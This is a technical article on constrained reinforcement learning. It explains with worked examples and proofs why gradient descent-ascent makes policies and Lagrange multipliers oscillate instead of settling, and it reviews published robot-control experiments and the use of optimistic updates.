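# Oscillation in constrained reinforcement learning: why gradient descent-ascent does not settle on a final policy, and what optimistic updates change

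## Constrained reinforcement learning and two meanings of convergence

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a measured cost below a limit. Engineers use it when pursuing reward alone would push a system too far, as with a robot that should run fast without overloading its joints, or a video encoder that should deliver the best picture within a fixed bit rate. The usual training method adjusts the agent's behaviour and a penalty weight on the cost against each other in small gradient steps. Theory guarantees that the average of all the behaviours during training approaches the right answer, but not that the final behaviour does, and the final behaviour is normally the one people deploy. One of several approaches that try to close this gap makes a small change to the gradient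 step, called an optimistic update.

In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for walking and had to keep its height below a limit. They used the Walker environment from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies, and trained the robot under a range of height limits. The two demands conflict because ordinary walking keeps the body upright, and within a single training run the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

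### The problem in terms of policies and in terms of time

At each step the robot is in some state s (the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action a (a set of forces on them). A policy π gives a probability for every action in every state. Each step has a reward r0(s, a), here for walking, and a cost r1(s, a), here the height of the body. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes each step count less than the one before. The value v0 of a policy is its expected discounted reward, and v1 is its expected discounted cost.

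A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of these pieces, a distribution ρ over starting states and a limit θ on the cost. The task is:

minimise −v0(π) subject to v1(π) ≤ θ

Minimising the negative of the reward is the same as maximising the reward. If there are several constraints, each has its own cost and limit. The limit applies to an expected average over time, not to each instant. For example, a robot can satisfy a height limit midway between standing tall and lying flat by spending half of its time in each position.

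Values are awkward functions of the policy, because a change in what the robot does in one state also changes which states it reaches afterwards. They become simple in terms of the occupancy measure d, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. On that scale, v0 is the sum of r0(s, a) d(s, a) over all pairs, and v1 is the same sum with r1. If the robot spends 70 per cent of its discounted time at height 1.2 and the rest at height 0.2, then v1 is 0.9, whichever policy produced those shares.

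Only some tables of shares are possible. The time spent in a state has to match the time that flows into it:

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here P is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. These equations, the objective and the cost limit are all linear in d, so the CMDP is a linear program in the occupancy measure. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) takes this result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. The solution gives a policy in which the probability of each action in a state is that action's share divided by the state's total share.

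The problem is not convex in the policy. A convex function is never higher at the halfway point between two inputs than the average of its values at those inputs, and this property lets simple gradient methods find a global minimum. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that in some CMDPs the objective lacks the required curvature and the set of allowed policies is not convex.

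A two-state problem makes the curvature concrete. It comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, who put a floor under a utility; with a cap on a cost instead, the example runs like this. In state A the agent can stay, for reward 0 and cost 1, or move to state B, for reward 1 and cost 2. In B every further step earns reward 1 at no cost, for ever. Let γ be 1/4 and let p be the probability of staying in A. Starting from A,

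v0 = (1 − p)/(1 − p/4) and v1 = 1 + v0/2

Always moving gives a reward value of 1, and always staying gives 0. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives 4/7, more than the average of 1/2, because an agent that stays at first may still leave later. The cost of this policy is 9/7, more than the average of 5/4 for the two extremes, so the cost is not convex in the policy. An agent that tossed the coin once at the start and stuck to the result would get the averages, 1/2 for reward and 5/4 for cost.

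### Why the best policy may have to be random

The same example has no deterministic solution when the agent starts in A with probability 7/9 and in B otherwise, and the limit is θ = 1. The constraint then holds only for p ≥ 1/2. Reward falls as p rises, so the only optimal policy is p = 1/2.

An unconstrained Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. This is because the possible occupancy measures in the linear program form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its best value at some corner. A cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where the policy has to mix two actions.

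For the robot, suppose that it had only two gaits: walking upright, with reward 1 and height 1, and lying still, with reward 0 and height 0. Let the limit be 0.5 and let p now stand for the share of time upright. Then v0 = p and v1 = p, and the best the robot can do is p = 0.5. (A real robot could also bend its knees, which is why the full problem is more interesting than this one.)

### The Lagrangian, and the multiplier as a price

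Gradient methods need a single objective. The Lagrangian supplies one by adding to the negative reward the excess of the cost over its limit, times a non-negative weight μ, the multiplier:

L(π, μ) = −v0(π) + μ(v1(π) − θ)

The policy minimises L and the multiplier μ maximises it. μ can be read as a penalty rate, where the robot loses μ units of reward for every unit of height above the limit and gains μ units for every unit below it. Raising μ therefore increases L when the policy violates the limit, while lowering μ towards its minimum of zero increases L when the height is below the limit.

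Ding and colleagues (2022) derive that loosening the limit by a small amount δ raises the best achievable reward by at most μ*δ, where μ* is the optimal multiplier. In the two-gait problem, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the best reward from 0.5 to 0.6, so μ* is 1.

A saddle point is a pair (π*, μ*) from which neither side gains by changing alone:

L(π*, μ) ≤ L(π*, μ*) ≤ L(π, μ*) for every policy π and every μ ≥ 0

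For the two-gait robot, the Lagrangian is L = (μ − 1)p − μ/2, and its saddle point is p = 0.5, μ = 1. L does not depend on μ when p = 0.5, because the excess is zero, or on p when μ = 1, because the reward and penalty cancel.

Although L is not convex in the policy, saddle points exist under a mild condition: some policy must stay strictly inside the limit, by a margin ξ. The order of minimising over policies and maximising over multipliers then does not affect the value, and μ* cannot exceed the difference in reward between the best policy and that safe one, divided by ξ. For the two-gait robot, lying still leaves a margin of 0.5 and earns no reward, so the bound is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which equals μ* in this case. An algorithm can use the bound to keep the multiplier inside a finite interval without excluding the solution.

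An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can fail to find the constrained optimum even when μ* is known and the penalty is folded into the reward. Ding and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, call the assumption that this works the scalarisation fallacy. At μ = 1, every policy of the two-gait robot scores the same, including the one that always walks upright and breaks the limit. Slightly below 1, the only best response is always walking upright, and slightly above 1, it is always lying down. No value of μ makes p = 0.5 the only best response. The policy and the multiplier therefore have to converge to the saddle point together, which is difficult.

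### One round of gradient descent-ascent

Primal-dual methods update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest of these methods. The policy has parameters w, such as the weights of a neural network, and the step size is η. Round k goes as follows.

1. The robot follows its current policy for some episodes. From these the algorithm estimates the average height v1 and the gradients of v0 and v1 with respect to w.
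2. The policy takes a step down the Lagrangian, towards more reward and, in proportion to the current price, less height: w_{k+1} = w_k + η(∇v0 − μ_k ∇v1).
3. The multiplier takes a step up the Lagrangian. It rises by η times the excess height, or falls by η times the slack, and stops at zero: μ_{k+1} = max(0, μ_k + η(v1 − θ)).

Both updates use the values from round k. The two-gait robot starts at p = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, with η = 0.1 and p itself as the parameter. The penalty is too small to discourage standing, so p rises to 0.95. The height is 0.4 above the limit, so μ rises to 0.54. μ keeps rising as long as the robot is too tall, and by the time p has fallen back to 0.5, μ is above 1 and pushes p further down.

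Many algorithms replace the plain gradient step with mirror descent, which is gradient descent with a chosen measure of distance between successive points. For a variable x with gradient g_k, the next point minimises

⟨g_k, x⟩ + (1/η) D(x, x_k)

The first term, an inner product, favors movement against the gradient, and the second penalizes distance from the current point. If D is half the squared straight-line distance, the result is ordinary gradient descent. For probabilities, a more natural choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The update then compares each action's reward minus μ times its cost with the policy's average in that state. It multiplies the action's probability by an exponential factor, which is above one if the action does better than average and below one if it does worse, and then rescales the probabilities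 so that they sum to one. Ding and colleagues showed in 2022 that the natural policy gradient, a widely used way of training policies, takes this form when every state-action pair has its own parameter. GDA is therefore a member of the mirror descent family, and results about the family apply to it.

### Average and last iterate

An iterate is the pair that an algorithm holds after a given round. Write z_k = (d_k, μ_k) for the occupancy measure and multiplier after round k, and Z* for the set of saddle points. Moskovitz and colleagues separate two properties that the word "converges" can cover:

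- Average-iterate convergence: the running average (1/K)(z_1 + … + z_K) approaches a point of Z* as K grows.
- Last-iterate convergence: z_K itself approaches a point of Z* as K grows.

Last-iterate convergence implies average-iterate convergence, because the running average of a convergent sequence has the same limit. But the averages can converge even when the iterates do not. For example, if the two-gait robot walks upright in odd rounds and lies down in even ones, while the multiplier alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, the averages approach the saddle point at p = 0.5 and μ = 1, although the policy and multiplier are not close to it in any round. For GDA with suitable step sizes, standard results on games guarantee only that the averages converge.

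The way a theorem measures violation can also hide oscillation. The guarantees of Ding and colleagues from 2022 bound the average of v1 − θ over all rounds, so a round 0.5 over the limit and a round 0.5 under it cancel to zero. A year later, Ding and colleagues themselves objected that average performance conceals the oscillation of the individual policies. They add that even for the last iterate, a guarantee of convergence in the limit is weak without a rate, because it allows arbitrarily slow progress and large swings over any finite stretch of training.

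If the average converges, one might use the average. The faithful way to do so is with a mixture policy, which draws one of the stored training policies at random and follows it for the whole episode, so its expected reward and cost are exactly the averages over training. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) works in the space of such mixtures, where the Lagrangian is linear in each of its two arguments.

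Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call mixture policies impractical for two reasons. The first is memory, because a mixture requires storing every policy that training passes through, which for a deep network means a full copy of the weights at each update. The second, which matters more for safety, is that a mixture meets the limit only when averaged over which policy is drawn. A mixture of the upright and the flat robot has an average height of 0.5 and satisfies the constraint exactly, yet half of its episodes run at height 1 throughout. The single policy that chooses at random at every step is also upright half of the time, but it alternates within each episode, so the average height over a long episode is close to the limit. Whether this difference matters depends on what the limit is for, and it would matter a great deal for heat or wear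 that builds up over a run.

Averaging the action probabilities state by state is simpler than using the mixture, but it gives a different policy and loses the guarantee. In the two-state problem, the difference was 4/7 against 1/2. Averaging the occupancy measures and deriving a policy from the result is sound, but it requires a table of how often the agent visits each state-action pair, which is infeasible for a robot with continuous joint angles.

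Averaging the weights of a neural network is even worse, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second returns the input unchanged when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives zeros, and the resulting network returns zero for every input. Similarly, averaging the weights of a policy that makes a robot walk and one that makes it lie down need not produce a policy that does half of each, or even one that moves the robot sensibly. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a CMDP with two states. Averaging over training worked when the policy was a table of probabilities, but averaging the parameters failed to converge when the policy was a network.

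## The oscillation seen in training runs

Moskovitz and colleagues plotted their Walker results both as an average over several training runs and as a single run. The averaged runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. Learning looks stable in the average at every height limit, but the single run swings between walking and lying down. Single runs often finish at one of these two extremes, so the robot's final behavior depends on when training stops.

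When the same researchers trained a robot with optimistic updates, it learned a kneeling walk that moved it forward while keeping it under the height limit. The standard agent typically ended up either flat on the ground, under the limit but going nowhere, or upright and over the limit.

The standard agent also oscillated in Reacher, where a jointed arm earns reward for keeping its tip inside a target area. Moskovitz and colleagues added a constraint on velocity. Sometimes the arm stopped inside the target, and sometimes it swung in a circle at full speed, regardless of the target. These extremes make sense only if the constraint sets a minimum speed, which is equivalent to an upper limit on the negative of the speed. The optimistic agent learned to move quickly while keeping the tip in the target, so here too a single policy could meet both demands.

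In a third task, Catch, the agent's behavior swings with the multiplier. The agent moves a paddle left or right to catch a falling ball. Each step in the three leftmost columns adds a cost of 0.2, and the limit for an episode is 1, so the paddle can spend five steps there, enough for about one trip. When the multiplier was rising rapidly, the agent caught the ball but stayed on the left too long and broke the limit. When the multiplier was dropping, the agent kept to the limit by not catching balls on the left.

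### How averaging over seeds hides the swings

Runs with different seeds oscillate with different timing, so averaging them hides much of the oscillation. When one robot is upright another is flat, and the average height comes out near the limit. If eight runs of the two-gait robot each move p smoothly between 0 and 1 with unrelated timing, the swings of the average are smaller than those of a single run by a factor of about √8, and the averaged curve typically moves only about 0.18 to either side of 0.5. This curve wrongly suggests that each robot has learned to spend half of its time upright.

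Error bands do not help much to reveal oscillation. The band is wide when half of the robots are upright and half are flat, but it is also wide when the runs have settled on different policies. Moskovitz and colleagues used eight seeds and drew bands of one standard error, which shrink as the number of runs grows. Runs that start from the same multiplier may oscillate in step at first and fall out of step later, in which case the average shows an early oscillation followed by what looks like convergence.

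Averaging scores over time also hides oscillation. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares agents whose multiplier followed the ordinary gradient update with agents trained at the best fixed multiplier found. The four navigation tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, and have a small robot on a plane reach or move things while avoiding hazards. The gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two, which is evidence against the claim that oscillation ruins training. But the scores are averages over the last 5 per cent of training. In an expanded version of the study, with eight tasks, this was 1.75 million of 35 million steps, which is long enough for several swings to cancel out.

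The expanded version also warns that a method with a good average can still produce individual runs that violate the constraint. Spoor and colleagues raise the option of storing policies during training and deploying the best one instead of the last. That could work for the two-gait robot, which passes through p = 0.5 on every swing. It is less certain to work for Walker, because a network shifting from walking to lying down may not pass through a competent kneeling walk.

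### Reports from other groups

The best-known earlier report is Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons while keeping its cost below a limit of 200. Both the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They also report numerous problematic cases in their other experiments.

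Spoor and colleagues also found oscillation when the multiplier followed the gradient update. Their result carries some extra weight because they were comparing existing methods, while most of the other reports come from papers that motivate a new method by describing how the standard one fails. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier, and describes training that alternates between constraint violations and overly cautious policies. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports oscillating multipliers in off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience of earlier policies. In these methods, the oscillation repeatedly leads the agent back to policies with high reward and high risk.

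*Saute RL* (2022) reports that none of the Lagrangian algorithms it tried converged on a Reacher task. This is weaker evidence of oscillation, because a run can fail to converge without oscillating. The reports cover walking robots, navigation and a paddle game, and several different learning algorithms, so oscillation is unlikely to be specific to one code base. They do not show how common it is. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, chose the robot tasks in their Oscillating Control Suite by looking for tasks and limits that made standard agents oscillate.

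### Limits that produce no swings

Whether training oscillates depends heavily on the choice of limit. In an appendix, Moskovitz and colleagues argue informally that, for a cost v1 between 0 and some maximum B, limits near the lowest or highest attainable cost rarely cause oscillation.

If θ = 0, the difference v1 − θ is never negative, so the multiplier never falls. As it rises, training puts more weight on cutting the cost, regardless of the effect on reward. If θ = B, the difference is never positive, so the multiplier falls until it reaches zero, and the policy is then trained on reward alone. In both cases one objective dominates and there is no oscillation. The problem is then close to an ordinary single-reward problem, which standard methods can solve.

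The argument is exact only at the two ends. Near them, a limit can make oscillation rare or hard to notice without removing it. Suppose the two-gait robot has a limit of 0.1. The multiplier rises by 0.9η in a round spent upright and falls by 0.1η in a round spent flat, so it can still oscillate. If the robot swings all the way between its two gaits and its average height approaches the limit, it spends about nine rounds flat for every round upright. About nine times out of ten, someone who inspects the final policy will find that it satisfies the limit.

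A method can score well on a benchmark whose constraints are easy to satisfy and still oscillate when a limit forces a trade-off with reward. The Real-World RL Suite is a set of simulated control tasks with constraints, for which Calian and colleagues chose a range of limits in 2020. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, those limits were deliberately extreme, to avoid oscillations. The published scores partly fit this account. On the suite's version of Walker, an agent with a fixed penalty weight earned a reward of about 982 with no violations in six of the twelve settings. In the hardest settings, it earned about 979 while violating the constraint heavily. In the six easier settings, obeying the constraint barely reduced reward, so there was little trade-off to cause oscillation.

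Whether a cost limit is extreme depends on the task. Spoor and colleagues set a limit of 25 in all four of their original tasks. In the Goal task, the cost scale on their plot of cost against penalty weight runs to about 40, so 25 is well inside the range. In the expanded study, they applied the same limit to a hopping robot, where the scale runs to 800 and 25 is close to the bottom. They now recommend testing each method at several limits, chosen from the measured trade-off between reward and cost. For studying oscillation, the useful limits lie between the cost of the safest policy and the cost of the policy that ignores the constraint.

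### What a training curve can establish

A plot of a single run can show that the current policy has not settled, how far it swings and how long each swing takes. It cannot show that the run would never have settled, because a swing that dies out slowly looks the same as a permanent one over a short stretch. A flat curve is not proof that the run has settled, either. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the multiplier's learning rate by a factor of 100 over training, and with steps that small, a curve can flatten just because the multiplier barely changes.

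The cause of the oscillation is even harder to infer from the curve. Stooke and colleagues observed that the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter cycle, and they compare this to a badly tuned integral controller, which corrects a system in proportion to its accumulated error. The multiplier accumulates the excess cost, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. But a multiplier with this update would lag behind any regular rise and fall in the cost, so the lag does not show that the multiplier caused the oscillation. If an unrelated instability in the network made the robot stand up and lie down at regular intervals, the multiplier would trail the cost by the same quarter cycle.

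Freezing the multiplier halfway through a run would be a simple way to separate the two cases, because it would test whether the multiplier also influences the policy. If the swings come from the interaction between the two, the regular alternation should stop, even if the robot then settles on the wrong gait. Moskovitz and colleagues ran a different experiment, in which they fixed the multiplier from the start of training to compare the agents' final scores.

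### Step size, delay and network error

Practitioners usually blame the multiplier's step size first. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate the constraint, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy too cautious. Stooke and colleagues note that the existing convergence proofs for these methods relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which gives this explanation some theoretical support.

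The Walker runs do not show whether a slower multiplier would have reduced the robot's oscillation, because Moskovitz and colleagues report only one learning-rate schedule for their agents that used IMPALA, a distributed learning algorithm. In those agents, the multiplier's learning rate was about 170 times the network's at both the start and the end of training. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the optimiser rescales the network's gradients and the agent maps the multiplier into a bounded range.

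Slowing the multiplier may not be enough. Suppose the two-gait robot learns so much faster than the multiplier that it always finds the best response to the current penalty, standing when μ is below 1 and lying down when it is above. If η = 0.1 and μ starts at 0.98, one round of standing raises μ to 1.03, and one round of lying down returns it to 0.98. The multiplier looks almost settled while the robot changes gait every round. A smaller η narrows the multiplier's movement further but leaves the robot's swings as large as before. Step size does affect the pattern. Stooke and colleagues cite a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr in which the multiplier's rate sets both the frequency of the swings and the time they take to die out.

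A second possible cause is delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes a persistent delay that keeps the multiplier cycling between too little penalty and too much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillation to phase lag and sensitivity to parameter settings.

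The delay, however, can come from stale data or from the update itself. The algorithm RC-D4PG, for example, updates its multiplier from a store of costs collected throughout training, so the multiplier responds partly to policies that no longer exist. Engineers can remove this kind of delay, but doing so does not stop the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues tested another algorithm on their two-state CMDP, using fresh episodes from the current policy to update the multiplier, and the policy and multiplier still circled the solution without reaching it. The second kind of delay arises because the multiplier adds up past violations and so takes time to rise and fall. An explanation based on this delay is largely compatible with the view that the interaction itself causes the swings.

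Noisy cost estimates are a less convincing explanation for the oscillation. Noise can disturb a policy and may sustain an oscillation that would otherwise fade, but on its own it should produce irregular jitter, and Stooke and colleagues saw a regular cycle. In the two-state problem, optimistic updates greatly reduced the oscillation. A smaller scatter remained, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to noise in the value estimates.

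That leaves function approximation errors, the mistakes a neural network makes when it estimates values for situations it has rarely or never seen. Moskovitz and colleagues measured how far an optimistic agent finished from the known saddle point of the two-state problem, and found that the distance grew sharply as its value estimates got worse. The multiplier can also be a network that gives each state a separate penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that such a network can wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones, which makes the oscillation worse.

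The oscillation also occurs without a neural network. Moskovitz and colleagues ran the standard method on the two-state problem with the policy stored as a table of probabilities, and the policy oscillated throughout training. In this problem, one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other gives neither, and the cost limit of 1/2 allows the first action at most half of the time.

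## Proofs that gradient descent-ascent circles the solution

The two-state problem is simple enough to work out by hand. Its reward and cost are the same quantity, so one number, d, describes a policy. Here d is the share of discounted time that the agent spends on the rewarded action. Both v0 and v1 equal d, and the limit is 1/2. The two-gait robot problem is the same, with walking upright as the rewarded action.

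### The two-state problem as the game xy

Putting these values into the Lagrangian gives

L = −d + μ(d − 1/2) = (μ − 1)(d − 1/2) − 1/2

The constant at the end has no effect on the gradients, so it can be dropped. If x = d − 1/2 is the excess over the limit and y = μ − 1 is the difference between the multiplier and its optimal value, the remaining term is the product xy, which the policy minimises over x and the multiplier maximises over y. The saddle point is x = y = 0, or d = 1/2 and μ = 1.

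Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) use this textbook game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* to show why two neural networks trained against each other may never settle. In the textbook version, x and y can take any value. In the CMDP, x must stay between −1/2 and 1/2 because d must stay between 0 and 1, and y must be at least −1 because μ cannot be negative.

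The same game is hidden in larger problems. Take any CMDP with one constraint and pick two policies, one that breaks the limit and earns more reward, and one that obeys it and earns less. Let t be the weight on the first policy when the agent mixes their occupancy measures, and let c be the difference between their costs. Reward and cost are both linear in t, and so

L = c(t − t*)(μ − μ*) + constant

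Here t* is the mixture that meets the limit exactly, and μ* is the multiplier at which the two policies have the same Lagrangian value. This formula describes the Lagrangian along an edge of the polytope when the best policy lies partway along that edge, as it often does when the limit is binding.

### Why the distance grows

With simultaneous updates, both sides use the values from round k:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηy_k and y_{k+1} = y_k + ηx_k

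Squaring both and adding them gives

x_{k+1}² + y_{k+1}² = x_k² − 2ηx_k y_k + η²y_k² + y_k² + 2ηx_k y_k + η²x_k²

The two cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(x_k² + y_k²). Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η², for any starting point and any step size η > 0. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) reach the same result in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* by showing that the eigenvalues of the update, 1 ± ηi, have magnitude greater than 1.

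The step (−ηy, ηx) is always at a right angle to the line from the saddle point to the current position, so it follows a tangent to a circle around the solution rather than heading towards it. Because the step is straight, it ends slightly outside the circle, and the next step starts from there.

Suppose that η = 0.1 and that training starts at d = 0.6 and μ = 1, a distance of 0.1 from the saddle point. Each step turns the pair by about 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps, and over one turn the distance grows by 37 per cent. After 324 steps it has grown fivefold, to 0.5, which is all the room that d has on either side of 1/2. Within the next half turn d runs into one of its bounds. (From this start it hits zero at step 343.)

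A smaller step size only delays this. With η = 0.01, the fivefold growth takes about 32,000 steps, and the pair makes 51 turns instead of five. Shrinking the step size during training does not help either, because each step still multiplies the squared distance by a number above 1. If the step size in round k is 0.1/√k, then after a million steps the pair has circled the saddle point about 32 times and is 7 per cent further away than when it started.

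Gradient steps fail here because xy has no curvature in either variable. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that GDA does converge from nearby starting points, for small enough steps, if the function curves strictly upwards in the minimising variable and strictly downwards in the maximising one. The Lagrangian of a CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure and linear in the multiplier, so it never meets that condition by itself. (Regularised methods add the missing curvature on purpose.)

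### The cycle between the bounds

The bounds on d stop the spiral from growing, but d and μ keep oscillating. With η = 0.1, μ falls by 0.05 per step at d = 0, because the cost there is 0.5 below the limit. Once μ drops below 1, d leaves the bound and rises to 1. There μ increases until it exceeds 1, and d falls back to 0. The pair ends up in a cycle of about 64 steps, in which d covers its whole range and μ moves between about 0.46 and 1.54.

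At the start of a cycle, d rises through 1/2 and the multiplier μ is at its lowest, so the agent moves toward spending all of its time on the rewarded action. There it collects the full reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.5. Meanwhile μ climbs, and after it passes 1 the agent takes the rewarded action less often. μ peaks when the cost is back at the limit, so the agent keeps cutting back until it earns no reward. Then μ falls, and d climbs back to 1/2. The multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is the lag that Stooke and colleagues saw in their four-legged robot.

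The agent breaks the limit in half of the steps. The multiplier rises by 1.08 in each cycle, which at η = 0.1 takes a total violation of 10.8, or about 0.17 per step averaged over all 64 steps. The average reward is 1/2, the best the constraint allows, but d is within 0.05 of 1/2 in only about four of the 64 steps, so someone who stops training at an arbitrary step will almost certainly end up with a bad policy.

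### What averaging guarantees

That the average comes out right is no accident, and for the constraint the proof takes two lines. The multiplier's update cuts off at zero, which can only raise the result, so

μ_{k+1} ≥ μ_k + η(v1(π_k) − θ)

Add this up over K steps. All the multipliers in the middle cancel, and dividing by ηK gives

average of v1(π_k) − θ ≤ (μ_K − μ_0)/(ηK) ≤ μ_K/(ηK)

The average violation is at most the final multiplier divided by the product of η and the number of steps. After 10,000 steps in the example, the average violation is at most 1.54/1,000, or about 0.0015.

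The proof assumes nothing about how the policy learns, so it holds for both neural network and tabular policies, as long as the algorithm measures the cost correctly. It also requires the multiplier μ to grow more slowly than K. If no policy can meet the limit, μ grows in proportion to K and the bound is useless.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has exceeded the limit. Staying under the limit lowers the multiplier, but never below zero, so the agent can offset only a limited amount of later excess this way.

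They also prove a bound on the reward, for a policy that is a best response to the current multiplier in every round. Write g_k for the excess v1(π_k) − θ, and B for the largest size it can have. Squaring the multiplier's update gives

μ_{k+1}² ≤ μ_k² + 2ημ_k g_k + η²B²

Since π_k is a best response, it does at least as well on the Lagrangian as the optimal policy π*, so μ_k g_k ≤ v0(π_k) − v0(π*). Substituting this bound, summing over K steps from μ_0 = 0, and using μ_K² ≥ 0 shows that the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2. In the example, B is 1/2, so with η = 0.1 the shortfall is at most 0.0125. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state explicitly that one cannot use the theorem to stop at some round and keep that round's policy.

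### The general argument from regret

GDA takes one small step per round instead of finding a best response, so it needs a different argument. The usual one uses regret, which is how much worse a side has done over K rounds than the best fixed choice would have done against the same moves of the other side:

R_π = Σ L(d_k, μ_k) − min_d Σ L(d, μ_k)

R_μ = max_μ Σ L(d_k, μ) − Σ L(d_k, μ_k)

When the two regrets are added, the sums of L(d_k, μ_k) cancel. L is linear in each argument, so its average over the rounds equals its value at the average. Writing d̄ and μ̄ for the averages,

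max_μ L(d̄, μ) − min_d L(d, μ̄) = (R_π + R_μ)/K

The left side, called the duality gap, is never negative and is zero only at a saddle point. If both regrets grow more slowly than K, the gap shrinks to zero and the averages approach the set of saddle points. The argument puts no restriction on the individual rounds.

It remains to bound the regret of a gradient step. Compare the current point z_k with any fixed alternative u. If the gradient is g_k, one descent step gives

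|z_{k+1} − u|² ≤ |z_k − u|² − 2η⟨g_k, z_k − u⟩ + η²|g_k|²

The middle term contains the regret of that round against u. Summed over K rounds, the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²K/2, where D is the width of the allowed set and G is the largest possible gradient. The second part comes from the same η² that causes the spiral. A step size of D/(G√K) makes the two parts equal and limits the total regret to DG√K. Dividing by K gives the average regret per round, so the gap shrinks like 1/√K.

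For the two-state problem with μ capped at 2, the bounds for the two sides add up to 2.5/η + 0.625ηK. Over K = 10,000 steps, the best choice is η = 0.02, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.025 and puts the average share within 0.025 of 1/2. With η fixed at 0.1, the guaranteed gap never falls below 0.0625. These guarantees can be loose. In the cycle above, μ never reaches zero, so the violation bound is an equality and the average share tends to exactly 1/2.

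### When even the average diverges

The argument needs a finite D and a finite G, and on the unbounded game xy both are infinite. Adding up the updates shows what happens there with a fixed step:

x̄ = (y_K − y_0)/(ηK) and ȳ = (x_0 − x_K)/(ηK)

The distance from the average to the saddle point is therefore the distance between the first and last iterates, divided by ηK. The distance between the iterates grows exponentially with K, while ηK grows only linearly, so the average diverges too, as Gidel and colleagues prove. With η = 0.1 and a start 0.1 from the saddle point, the last iterate is about 14.5 away after 1,000 steps and the average is about 0.14 away. After 2,000 steps, the distances are about 2,100 and 10.

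Moskovitz and colleagues write that the average of GDA's iterates converges on this game even though the iterates themselves diverge. That is wrong if the step size is fixed and the variables are unbounded. It is true if both variables are bounded and the step size shrinks suitably, or if the step size is of order 1/√K for a run of K steps. With η = 1/√K, the squared distance from the solution grows over K steps by a factor of (1 + 1/K)^K, which is always below e ≈ 2.72. The iterates therefore stay within 1.65 times their starting distance from the solution, and their average ends up within 2.65/√K times that starting distance.

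A CMDP already bounds the occupancy measure, and an algorithm can put the cap from section one on the multiplier.

### The right multiplier does not give the right policy

Even if averages are reliable, it is not enough to average only the multipliers, which takes no memory, and then train a new policy with μ fixed at μ* = 1. This is the most extreme form of the scalarisation fallacy. The term (μ − 1)(d − 1/2) vanishes at μ = 1, so every policy scores the same, as with the two-gait robot, and the reward cannot be used to choose between them.

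The optimal multiplier gives the right value but may not identify a single policy, because many policies can share that value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best Lagrangian value over multipliers equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. In the example, both are −1/2, the negative of the best reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two constraints, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It earns reward for time at the base but must spend at least a third of its time in each region. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Each region has a multiplier that weights any shortfall in the time spent there. If both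 multipliers are below 1, the best response is to be at the base every other step. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best response is to stay in that region forever. If both are 1, every policy is a best response.

They argue that such problems are common. The optimal policies of a CMDP are always among the best responses to μ*. Fixing the multiplier at μ* makes the problem unconstrained, so at least one best response is deterministic. But a CMDP often has only stochastic solutions, and then there are at least two best responses and the deterministic one is wrong. If there is only one best response, it is the solution, and training at the fixed multiplier works.

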